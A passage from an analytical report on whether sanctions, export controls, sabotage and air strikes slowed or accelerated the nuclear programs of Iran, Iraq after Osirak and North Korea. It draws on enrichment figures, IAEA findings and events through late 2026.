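Volpe argues that Iran expanded enrichment partly to have something to trade. Hossein Mousavian, a member of Rouhani's negotiating team, later said that Rouhani had exploited the loose terms of the 2003 suspension "to create facts on the ground". The thousands of idle machines in 2013 fit this account, since a centrifuge can have bargaining value before it enriches any uranium. The sudden halt once Iran wanted a deal fits too. Fortune (2025) reported that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent rose by almost half between February and May 2025, during a period of talks with the Trump administration.

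If Volpe is right, sanctions caused some of the growth, because Iran wanted them lifted and saw adding centrifuges as a way to bargain for relief.

But the tactic can go wrong. In May 2010, as the Security Council prepared new sanctions, Iran told Brazil and Turkey that it would accept the fuel swap it had rejected the previous autumn. By then its stockpile of low-enriched uranium had grown from 1,500 kilograms to about 2,300, so exporting 1,200 would have left it with enough for a bomb if enriched further. The United States rejected the deal. Volpe concludes that a larger program makes a promise of restraint harder to believe, so a state gets the best terms soon after it acquires the technology.

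Bargaining also can't explain why Iran started its enrichment program. Iran planned both Natanz and Fordow in secret, and it couldn't trade away plants that the other side didn't know about.

### What Iran couldn't buy

Others think that export controls limited the number and quality of Iran's centrifuges. The Center for American Progress cited research by the Institute for Science and International Security to argue that Iran still depended on imports of specialised materials and pumps, all of which UN sanctions restricted. The institute's researchers thought the shortages were forcing Iran to use poorer designs, which slowed it further. Harper, writing for the Stimson Center, found the evidence mixed. Several reports indicated that sanctions had held back the second-generation machines, while others said that Iran was getting around the sanctions for most of what it needed.

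The types of centrifuge Iran installed support the shortage argument. In November 2013, almost 95 percent were first-generation models, copied from a design that Pakistan had used decades earlier. This also fits Kemp's argument that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Controls have more effect on more advanced centrifuges.

Iran's total of 19,500 centrifuges may partly reflect the success of technology denial. A country that can't make good centrifuges needs more bad ones to produce the same amount of enriched uranium. If Iran had been able to buy what it wanted, it might have had fewer machines and more output. The rising count shows Iran's effort, but it is a poor measure of how fast the program was advancing.

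The limit did not last. By early 2025, the advanced centrifuges enriching uranium in Iran outnumbered the first-generation ones, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, which describes Iran's knowledge of how to design and make them as irreversible. Iran had only slightly more centrifuges than in 2013, but they were much better. Export controls probably delayed the advanced machines by several years, but Iran eventually learned to make them.

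Indigenization fits Iran best of the three backfire claims. Iran's push for self-reliance began during the war with Iraq, when an American-led embargo left its forces short of weapons and the Revolutionary Guards set up their own research centres and arms factories. But Iranian engineers developed the second generation of centrifuges from drawings supplied by the Khan network. They became self-reliant by improving on foreign technology, much as India's engineers had done with a Canadian reactor.

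### The right to enrich

Denial gave Iran a grievance that India and Pakistan did not have, because Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. At the treaty's 1995 review conference, Iranian diplomats opposed extending the treaty indefinitely and complained that the United States was blocking such help. Iranian officials also debated leaving the treaty. They resented the 1994 American deal with North Korea, which had openly broken the rules. Iran's complaint was less convincing because it was hiding its own centrifuge work from the IAEA.

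After 2006 the government used the same argument to keep enriching through four rounds of Security Council sanctions, saying the treaty entitled it to the full range of civilian nuclear work, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran and the IAEA*. Politicians who agreed on little else shared this position. Rouhani's team insisted on Iran's right to enrich in 2005, Ahmadinejad's did so throughout his presidency, and the question nearly caused the 2013 talks to fail. In 2003, chanting hardliners had surrounded the palace where Rouhani agreed to suspend enrichment, protesting even a temporary halt.

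Iranians were much less united about how much to sacrifice for enrichment. At first, sanctions did little to weaken the hardliners. High oil prices paid for generous social spending until 2008, and companies tied to the Revolutionary Guards took over business that foreign firms had left. The later oil and banking sanctions made defiance far more expensive, and many conservatives turned against Ahmadinejad's faction. In 2013 voters chose the candidate who promised sanctions relief. He did not promise to give up enrichment, and his deal preserved it. Under the sanctions, Iran remained determined to keep the technology but became unwilling to keep expanding the program regardless of the economic damage.

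### UN sanctions return

Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions in September 2025. Three months earlier, Israeli and American attacks had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges. Iran was not enriching uranium for the first time since 2006, so centrifuge counts can no longer show whether new sanctions lead to growth in enrichment.

By December, Kahalzadeh (2025) judged that both sides had implicitly accepted the end of the 2015 deal, and that Iran faced more economic and political pressure than at any time since 1979. Researchers at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy asked whether sanctions still had a purpose if the United States and Israel were prepared to bomb any program Iran rebuilt.

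The restored export ban has been hard to enforce because Russia and China deny that it is in force. In June 2026 eight governments, including the United States, France, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, urged every UN member to apply it (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026). By September the UN sanctions committee was paralysed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China then vetoed an American proposal to keep UN experts monitoring the sanctions (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The United States began seeking support for a new international monitoring body (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

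Iran has responded by refusing to cooperate. In September 2026, Western governments prepared a resolution against it at the IAEA's board. Iranian officials called this a desperate move that showed the restored sanctions had failed, according to *Iran slams Western UN referral push as ‘desperate action’* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. The board then reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

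At a Security Council meeting in October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to let inspectors back in immediately. They had been without access to Iran's key nuclear sites since the attacks of June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The agency last estimated that, as of 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, Israel National News reported. Inspectors have been unable to verify what has happened to it since.

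## What did sabotage and air strikes do to Iran's program?

Export bans and sanctions slowed Iran's enrichment but did not end it, and Iran's adversaries also turned to force. Critics say that force, like denial, makes a government more determined to get the bomb. If so, the effect should be easiest to see after an attack.

In the earlier formula, denial lowers a program's productivity, while destroying a plant adds to the work left to do. Either one speeds up the program only if the government raises its effort by more than enough to make up for the loss.

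| Episode | Physical loss | Recovery | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Nearly 1,000 centrifuges | Less than a year | Tighter security |
| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | No plant damaged | Not applicable | Law requiring more enrichment and less inspection |
| Sabotage at Natanz, April 2021 | Perhaps thousands of centrifuges | Months | Enrichment to 60 percent within a week |
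| Air strikes, June 2025 | All three enrichment plants known to be operating | No known restart | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |
| War from 28 February 2026 | At least six more sites | Unknown | No inspection of bombed sites |

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that interfered with the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, Stuxnet ruined nearly 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges. Iran was adding about 1,900 centrifuges a year at the time, so the loss equaled roughly six months of installation.

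Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage from Stuxnet circumstantial and suggests that the attack may even have helped Iran. She gave two reasons, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, and foreign governments thought the program had suffered a major setback, which left Iran "to progress quietly". The first reason is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the fact that the United States and Europe imposed their heaviest sanctions on Iran between 2010 and 2012.

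Barzashka compared the program only with its own past, and she also conceded that enrichment might have grown even faster without Stuxnet. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist quoted by the Cato Institute, thought Stuxnet had at best caused a temporary slowdown.

Ralph Langner, a security consultant who analysed the malware, is more impressed. His *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013) describes a subtler version that had infected Iranian systems as early as 2007, and concludes that cyberweapons work. But Iran's low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, so Stuxnet can't have crippled enrichment for long. A delay of some months fits the evidence best. Stuxnet also didn't provoke the move to 20 percent enrichment, which Iran had announced for other reasons months before the malware became public.

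### A killing, a law and 60 percent enrichment

On 27 November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh outside Tehran, and Iran blamed Israel. Fakhrizadeh had led Iran's nuclear weapons work, which American intelligence judged that Iran had halted in 2003. The killing damaged no nuclear facilities, and if that judgment was right, there was no active weapons program for it to delay.

Within days, parliament passed a law ordering the government to enrich to 20 percent and install more advanced centrifuges. The law also required the government to end the extra inspections accepted under the 2015 deal unless Iran got relief from sanctions within two months. Iran resumed 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and cut back inspections in February.

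Parliament was already considering the bill before the killing. The bill's main demand was an end to American sanctions. President Rouhani's government opposed it and might have held it off, but the killing probably made that impossible.

On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. One Iranian member of parliament said it had damaged thousands of centrifuges, and anonymous intelligence officials told reporters that repairs would take at least nine months. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium kept growing, but more slowly. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and it started doing so that week. Rouhani presented the decision as a reply to the sabotage.

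This episode is the most direct evidence of backlash. The sabotage reduced how much uranium Iran could enrich, but Iran responded by enriching some uranium to a level much closer to weapons grade. It may also have been seeking leverage in the talks on reviving the 2015 deal, which had opened in Vienna five days before the explosion. Iran kept producing uranium enriched to 60 percent long after any immediate anger would have faded, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms. The failure of those talks and the continuing sanctions probably explain more of that stockpile than the sabotage does.

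### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined about a week later. The two governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. In 12 days the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel also killed more than ten nuclear scientists.

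American officials disagreed about how long Iran would need to recover. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at months rather than years, but the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said newer intelligence showed far more severe damage (Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*).

By November 2026, 17 months later, nobody had shown publicly that Iran was enriching again. The leaked estimate may have been too low, but an estimate of months assumes that a government starts rebuilding at once, and Iran may have chosen to wait. A satellite image from January 2026 shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. Iran may have been rebuilding there, or it may only have wanted to hide the site from satellites.

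Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. It also resumed negotiations. By 26 February 2026, when that winter's third round of talks ended, Iran was offering to pause enrichment, accept monitoring and later enrich only as much as its reactors needed. An official familiar with the talks described the offer in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was within reach.

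The offer is evidence against a simple backlash, since Iran was proposing limits eight months after losing its plants. But Iran would have given up little by pausing, because its known plants were already out of action.

### The war of 2026

Trump said on 27 February that he was "not happy" with the talks, and the United States and Israel attacked the next day. The first strikes did not target nuclear sites. Strikes over the following days hit the entrances to the enrichment plant at Natanz, buildings at Isfahan, a laboratory in Tehran and a site that Israel linked to weapons work, according to FDD's *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve* (2026). Few valuable nuclear targets remained after 2025, as CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* points out, so the attackers turned to offices and research buildings.

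These strikes may still have done a lot of damage, because a country needs more than enriched uranium to make a weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images to count at least six destroyed nuclear-related sites, and concluded that Iran would now need much longer to complete a bomb (summarised in The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). Satellite images can show that a building was destroyed, but not whether Iran had already moved the equipment and staff.

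Kelsey Davenport, who wrote the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), is more doubtful that force can solve the problem. She expects Iran to keep its nuclear expertise, and probably key materials, after the war. She also warned in March that bombs might not reach some sites. Iran is building one of them, known as Pickaxe, under a mountain near Natanz, and it may be deeper than the plant at Fordow. Iran says it will assemble centrifuges there.

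According to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026), a preliminary peace deal was in place by mid-June. It did not settle the nuclear dispute. In October, US Vice President JD Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity before the war could end.

### What inspectors can no longer see

The attacks destroyed much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but they also left the rest of the world knowing far less about what remained. Until the bombing began, inspectors could visit all of Iran's declared nuclear sites and state its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to the nearest tenth of a kilogram.

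In March 2026 Grossi, the IAEA's head, said a little over 200 kilograms of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium was probably underground at Isfahan. That would be enough for about five weapons if Iran enriched it further. The rest may be at Natanz or Fordow, and the strikes may have destroyed some of it. Iran may also have moved some. On 16 June 2025, three days into the bombing, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials.

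In a report sent to governments on 13 November 2026, the agency singled out an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in or whether it holds nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan. Because the agency has so little information, it can't confirm that Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

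Iran told the UN nuclear agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and asked for assurances that the agency would keep its data confidential. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran promised to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September.

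At the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

Iran has some reason to fear that inspectors' findings could help an attacker choose targets. Keeping inspectors out also gives it something to trade. In September its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. Iran would behave much the same if it were hiding material for a bomb, so its refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of its intentions.

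Some of the uncertainty predates the air strikes. In 2021 Iran cut back inspections under the law passed after Fakhrizadeh's death, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. For the next four years Iran could make more centrifuges than inspectors saw installed at Natanz and Fordow. If it put some in storage, the bombing of those plants may have missed them. Davenport thinks it very unlikely that the United States and Israel have kept track of every centrifuge.

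### Iraq after Osirak

Iraq's experience shows how far a nuclear program can advance in secret after a strike. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, after much waste, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

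Dan Reiter, an American political scientist, had reached a similar view earlier in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), which reports that Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and eventually put him in charge. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while work continued elsewhere.

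The claim that Iraq had no weapons program before the strike is less certain. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam had ordered a bomb in December 1979, but several people who knew the program have accused Hamza of exaggerating. Reiter thinks the strike strengthened an existing commitment.

The main objection is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter examines, argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, which it could not master in time. The strike would then have delayed Iraq if Osirak could have supplied a bomb sooner. Tamsett assumed that the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, but Israel's estimate was about 8 and the CIA's was about 1. The US Congressional Research Service thought that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for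 one weapon, even if it evaded every inspection.

By those figures, Iraq would have had its first bomb's worth of plutonium sometime between 1991 and 2011. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a weapon once his centrifuges were ready in 1993 or 1994. The strike may therefore have set Iraq back a couple of years or saved it well over a decade. The strike is unlikely to have caused a long delay, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to take plutonium from Osirak, and France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

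In the 2011 Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that attacks work best against nuclear programs that have barely begun. She warned that a strike on Iran, which could already enrich uranium but had no consensus on building a weapon, might speed up its work. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Iran has also had much less time than Iraq did to rebuild undisturbed, because only eight months separated the two bombing campaigns against it.

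The brief also warned that strikes can create a false sense of security by driving a program into secrecy. Foreign governments learned the size of Iraq's secret program only after the country's defeat in 1991 let inspectors in. In Iran, no outsider can yet say how many centrifuges survive, where much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is, or whether the country's leaders have decided to build a bomb.

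## Why did North Korea's arsenal grow under the heaviest sanctions?

North Korea has gone much further than Iran, under heavier restrictions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that it had about 60 nuclear warheads in January 2026, 30 more than in 2023, according to *President Lee* (2026), a South Korean news article. The Security Council's trade bans of 2016–17 were in force throughout those years. But the weapons effort is much older than the bans. North Korea's main plutonium reactor started up in 1986, 20 years before the first UN sanctions.

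### A reactor that needed no foreign fuel

The Soviet Union trained North Korean nuclear scientists from the 1950s and supplied a small research reactor, which began operating at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, in 1965. The Soviets were less willing to supply a power reactor. Soviet and Hungarian archives show that North Korean officials repeatedly asked for one in the 1960s and 1970s and that Moscow put them off.

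Around 1980 North Korea began building its own reactor at Yongbyon, based on a British design. It ran on natural uranium, which the country could mine, so no supplier could shut it down by withholding fuel, as the United States had threatened to do at Tarapur. North Korea later built a reprocessing plant nearby. In 1985 the Soviet Union finally agreed to supply power reactors, after persuading North Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but never built them.

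Moscow's reluctance to supply power reactors is the best evidence in North Korea's case that a refusal helped lead the country toward a bomb. Soviet power reactors would probably have come with inspectors and a duty to return the used fuel, while the reactor North Korea built itself was well suited to making plutonium. Still, North Korea may have wanted such a reactor whatever Moscow offered.

American pressure explains the timing less well. The United States began to relax its embargo in the late 1980s, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *Sanctions Special Report*. The plutonium program was growing at the time.

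### Eight years without new plutonium

North Korea first let the IAEA inspect its plutonium plants in 1992. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. The rods contained enough plutonium for roughly five weapons. The Clinton administration considered both UN sanctions and an air strike, and North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June and reopened negotiations.

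Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped building two much larger reactors and let inspectors monitor the stored fuel rods. In return, an American-led consortium was to build it two light-water power reactors, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, the consortium would deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

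The freeze held at the listed sites for eight years. North Korea could have separated the plutonium in the stored rods in 1994 or 1995, but did not until 2003. The two unfinished reactors could together have made more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, about five times the country's stock today. They decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never completed them. This deal, in which foreign governments offered to supply nuclear technology, seems to have delayed the plutonium program more than any export ban did. The threat of sanctions and bombing probably helped persuade North Korea to accept it.

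The deal did not stop work elsewhere, and in the late 1990s North Korea was acquiring centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korean officials about a secret enrichment program. The Americans said the officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. That year it restarted the reactor and separated the plutonium from the stored rods. It first tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

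Supporters of the deal argue that the United States gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of an enrichment effort that was still years from producing anything. North Korea didn't show foreigners an enrichment plant until 2010. Critics point out that North Korea was cheating while it was still receiving oil under the deal. But the consortium building the reactors was also far behind schedule, and didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK* (Ryder, Ham and Park) points out that the United States had also kept its own sanctions in place despite the agreement.

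The program clearly sped up after 2002, most likely because the collapse of the Agreed Framework freed North Korea to use plutonium it already had. The Yongbyon plants needed few foreign nuclear goods, so the program did not speed up because North Korea had learned to do without them.

### Six tests and the resolutions that followed

| Test | Years since previous test | Latest Security Council step before it | Council's response |
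|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | – | Resolution 1695, July 2006, after missile tests | Resolution 1718, October 2006 |
| 25 May 2009 | 2.6 | Statement, April 2009, after a rocket launch | Resolution 1874, June 2009 |
| 12 February 2013 | 3.7 | Resolution 2087, January 2013, after a rocket launch | Resolution 2094, March 2013 |
| 6 January 2016 | 2.9 | Resolution 2094, March 2013 | Resolution 2270, March 2016 |
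| 9 September 2016 | 0.7 | Resolution 2270, March 2016 | Resolution 2321, November 2016 |
| 3 September 2017 | 1.0 | Resolution 2371, August 2017, after long-range missile tests | Resolution 2375, September 2017 |

The tests led to the resolutions in the last column. It is harder to establish whether Council action also led to tests. The best evidence that it did comes from 2009 and 2013. In April 2009, after the Council condemned its rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors who had returned under a later agreement and threatened a nuclear test unless the Council apologised. In January 2013, two days after Resolution 2087, it announced that it would conduct another test. But a test site takes months to prepare, so North Korea may have decided to test before the Council acted and then blamed the Council.

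North Korea tested nuclear weapons most often in 2016 and 2017, when the Council was imposing its heaviest sanctions. But the first of these tests, in January 2016, came almost three years after the Council's previous sanctions resolution and before the Council first targeted the whole economy. Kim Jong Un, who came to power in December 2011, ordered four of the country's six nuclear tests and was also hurrying to build missiles that could reach the United States.

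North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 2017, and the Council tightened the sanctions again that December. The order of events alone can't establish that moderate sanctions provoked the earlier tests or that severe ones stopped them. Kim said in April 2018 that the tests ended because the weapons worked and needed no more testing. He went on producing fissile material, so the end of the tests is a poor measure of the program's speed.

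### Better middlemen at a higher price

John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how sanctions affected North Korea's state trading companies, the government firms that buy both lawful and forbidden goods abroad. Over three years, they interviewed defectors who had worked for these companies. They presented their results at an event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016). They examined only whether sanctions kept weapons technology out of the country, not whether economic pressure could change its leaders' minds.

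According to the study summarized in the Belfer Center's *Stopping North Korea, Inc*, sanctions made it riskier for private Chinese companies to act as middlemen for North Korea. Instead of refusing the business, the companies charged higher commissions, which attracted larger firms that were better at getting the goods. North Korean managers, who had once made day trips across the border, moved their families to Chinese cities and learned how the market worked. *Stopping North Korea, Inc* concludes that denial had not worked and had in some ways improved North Korea's ability to buy.

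This is the most specific account of backfire for any of the four countries, but it concerns purchasing, not the speed of the weapons program. Park and Walsh compared North Korea's buyers with the same buyers under weaker sanctions, not under open trade. With open trade, the buyers could have bought directly from manufacturers without paying anyone to take a risk. In the earlier formula, sanctions lowered the program's productivity, and North Korea then paid better middlemen to restore some of it. Sanctions would have left the program better off only if North Korea would never have hired good middlemen in the absence of sanctions.

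China's growth may also explain much of the change. Park dated the change from October 2009, when Chinese premier Wen Jiabao took a large delegation to Pyongyang and signed economic agreements, which Chinese firms took as a sign that trade with North Korea was legal. High coal prices then gave North Korean companies plenty of money to spend in China. Most of the trade was harmless, according to Park, but the same channels could carry goods for the weapons programs. The companies might have settled in China even without sanctions, because their business was there.

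*Sanctioning North Korea*, a study of the country's trade after the 2009 test, complicates this objection. It finds that the nuclear crisis pushed North Korea towards China and other partners with little interest in enforcing sanctions. If so, the pressure indirectly caused some of the trade that helped the buyers.

Jonathan Pollack, a Korea specialist who commented on the study at the event, also cautioned that the interviews were few and dated from 2014, and that the trade figures stopped in 2011, before trade with China levelled off. He asked whether there was a limit to the commissions North Korea could pay, and whether the trading companies were following a central plan or working partly for their managers' own profit.

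Park and Walsh thought governments should keep trying to block North Korea's purchases, since they expected parts of the weapons programs to go on needing foreign goods. They found that large Chinese financial firms, afraid of losing business in New York, were hiring compliance staff to avoid dealings with North Korea. Park and Walsh wanted China to use its own anti-corruption laws against the middlemen before a deal was done, and other governments to pay for information. Walsh complained that governments counted each new resolution as a success, which he compared to judging a medicine by the number of prescriptions written.

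### Was anyone enforcing the sanctions?

Others think sanctions failed because governments hardly enforced them. A 2014 blog post, *John S. Park of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks North Korea has …*, accepted Park's view that North Korea had become better at evading them, but argued that the US Treasury had beaten skilled money launderers before and could do so again with enough investigators.

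RAND's *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* maps the country's sanctions-evasion network, identifies the people and companies whose loss would damage it most, and compares them with those under sanctions. Many of the most important ones appeared never to have been sanctioned. North Korea rarely faced strict denial, so its improved purchasing is weak evidence against that policy.

The outcome depended mainly on China, which by the mid-2010s accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade. In 2013, Chinese ministries issued a 236-page list of goods banned for export to North Korea. Park judged that the list had failed, because nuclear and missile tests increased afterwards. He found it more encouraging that in 2016 Chinese authorities detained the head of a trading group in the border city of Dandong over dealings with North Korea.

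China enforced the 2016–17 trade bans much more seriously, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent in 2018. Stangarone (2021), in *Removing Sanctions on North Korea*, judges that the sanctions cut the country's lawful income but seem less effective by other measures.

The loss of income probably mattered to Kim. At a summit with President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon plants if the Council lifted the main economic sanctions of 2016–17. Trump wanted the deal to include other enrichment sites too, and the talks collapsed. As with Iran, broad economic sanctions led to an offer that export bans alone had not. But North Korea already had bombs and was not offering to give them up.

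Enforcement then broke down. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new Security Council sanctions after a long-range missile test. North Korea began supplying Russia with shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated sanctions evasion since 2009. China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated from satellite images that Russia had sent North Korea more than a million barrels of oil by that November, over twice the Council's yearly limit on refined products.

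Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team, but it lacks the UN's authority. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026. The latest doubling of SIPRI's estimate thus coincided with the weakest enforcement in years. Heavy sanctions remained formally in place, but two permanent members of the Security Council were no longer willing to apply them in full.

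### What North Korea makes and what it still buys

Most of the recent growth in the arsenal must have come from enriched uranium, because the plutonium stock has grown little. North Korea reportedly declared 37 kilograms of plutonium in June 2008. SIPRI put the stock at about 40 kilograms at the beginning of 2025, after allowing for material used in tests. That might be enough for ten weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the latest reprocessing campaign added only four to six kilograms.

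Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when the Khan network collapsed, wrote that it had given North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a plant at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea must have made the rest or assembled them from imported parts.

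In 2013 Kemp, the centrifuge specialist, and a colleague studied North Korean technical publications and news reports. They concluded that the country could probably make the main centrifuge parts itself and might have begun doing so as early as 2009. If they were right, export controls on these parts had become much less effective before the Council imposed its heaviest sanctions. No outsider has inspected the factories, though, and North Korea had good reason to exaggerate its self-reliance to a visiting American. The claim is more believable because the country later built several more plants.

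North Korea still relied on imported electronics for some of its weapons, however. In 2024 Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. It found more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them from companies based in the United States. Most had been made in 2021 or later, at least four years after the Council extended its bans to electrical equipment. The missile was not part of the enrichment program, but it shows that North Korea could still get foreign parts when they were common enough.

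So North Korea did indigenize its production of fissile material, but only partly indigenized the rest of its program. Its engineers had started from foreign designs, as India's and Iran's had.

### A nuclear state by law

North Korea has written its determination to keep nuclear weapons into law. It described itself as a nuclear-armed state in its constitution in 2012 and passed a law on its nuclear status in April 2013, weeks after its third test and Resolution 2094. A September 2022 law set out when it might use nuclear weapons, including cases in which it might use them first, and Kim called the country's nuclear status irreversible. A year later, the government amended the constitution to include the policy of building up its nuclear forces.

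Kim could change any of these laws, so they don't bind him as they might bind an elected government, but they do make a retreat more embarrassing. The dates of the 2012 and 2013 measures suggest that his government had committed to keeping the bomb before it faced sanctions on its whole economy.

North Korean state media usually gave survival as the reason for the nuclear program. After the test of January 2016, the official news agency recalled that Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programs. Fear of attack or overthrow explains the program's persistence better than anger at sanctions does, because that fear was present during the Soviet collapse, the famine of the 1990s and the relaxation of American sanctions. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because North Korean officials also present sanctions as proof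 that the United States wants to destroy their state.

Sanctions may now have less effect on whether North Korea keeps the bomb than on what it wants in return for talks. Kim has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects the country's status as a nuclear state. Experts cited in ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) think he wants that recognition so he can demand an end to UN sanctions. When IAEA members adopted a resolution expressing concern in 2026, his sister Kim Yo-jong called the country's nuclear status "absolute" and described those hoping for disarmament as "idiots".

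### The new plants of 2026

In a report dated 28 August 2026, the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by matching state media photographs of Kim's June visit with satellite images taken during construction. According to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026), the photographs indicate cascades on two floors, and the building could hold up to 28 cascades. Financial News (2026) reported that this would make it the largest of the known sites. The agency also saw signs that an annex built in 2024 at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had been enriching uranium since January.

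Workers began another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). North Korea is also thought to have a plant at Kusong. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that four enrichment plants were running every day.

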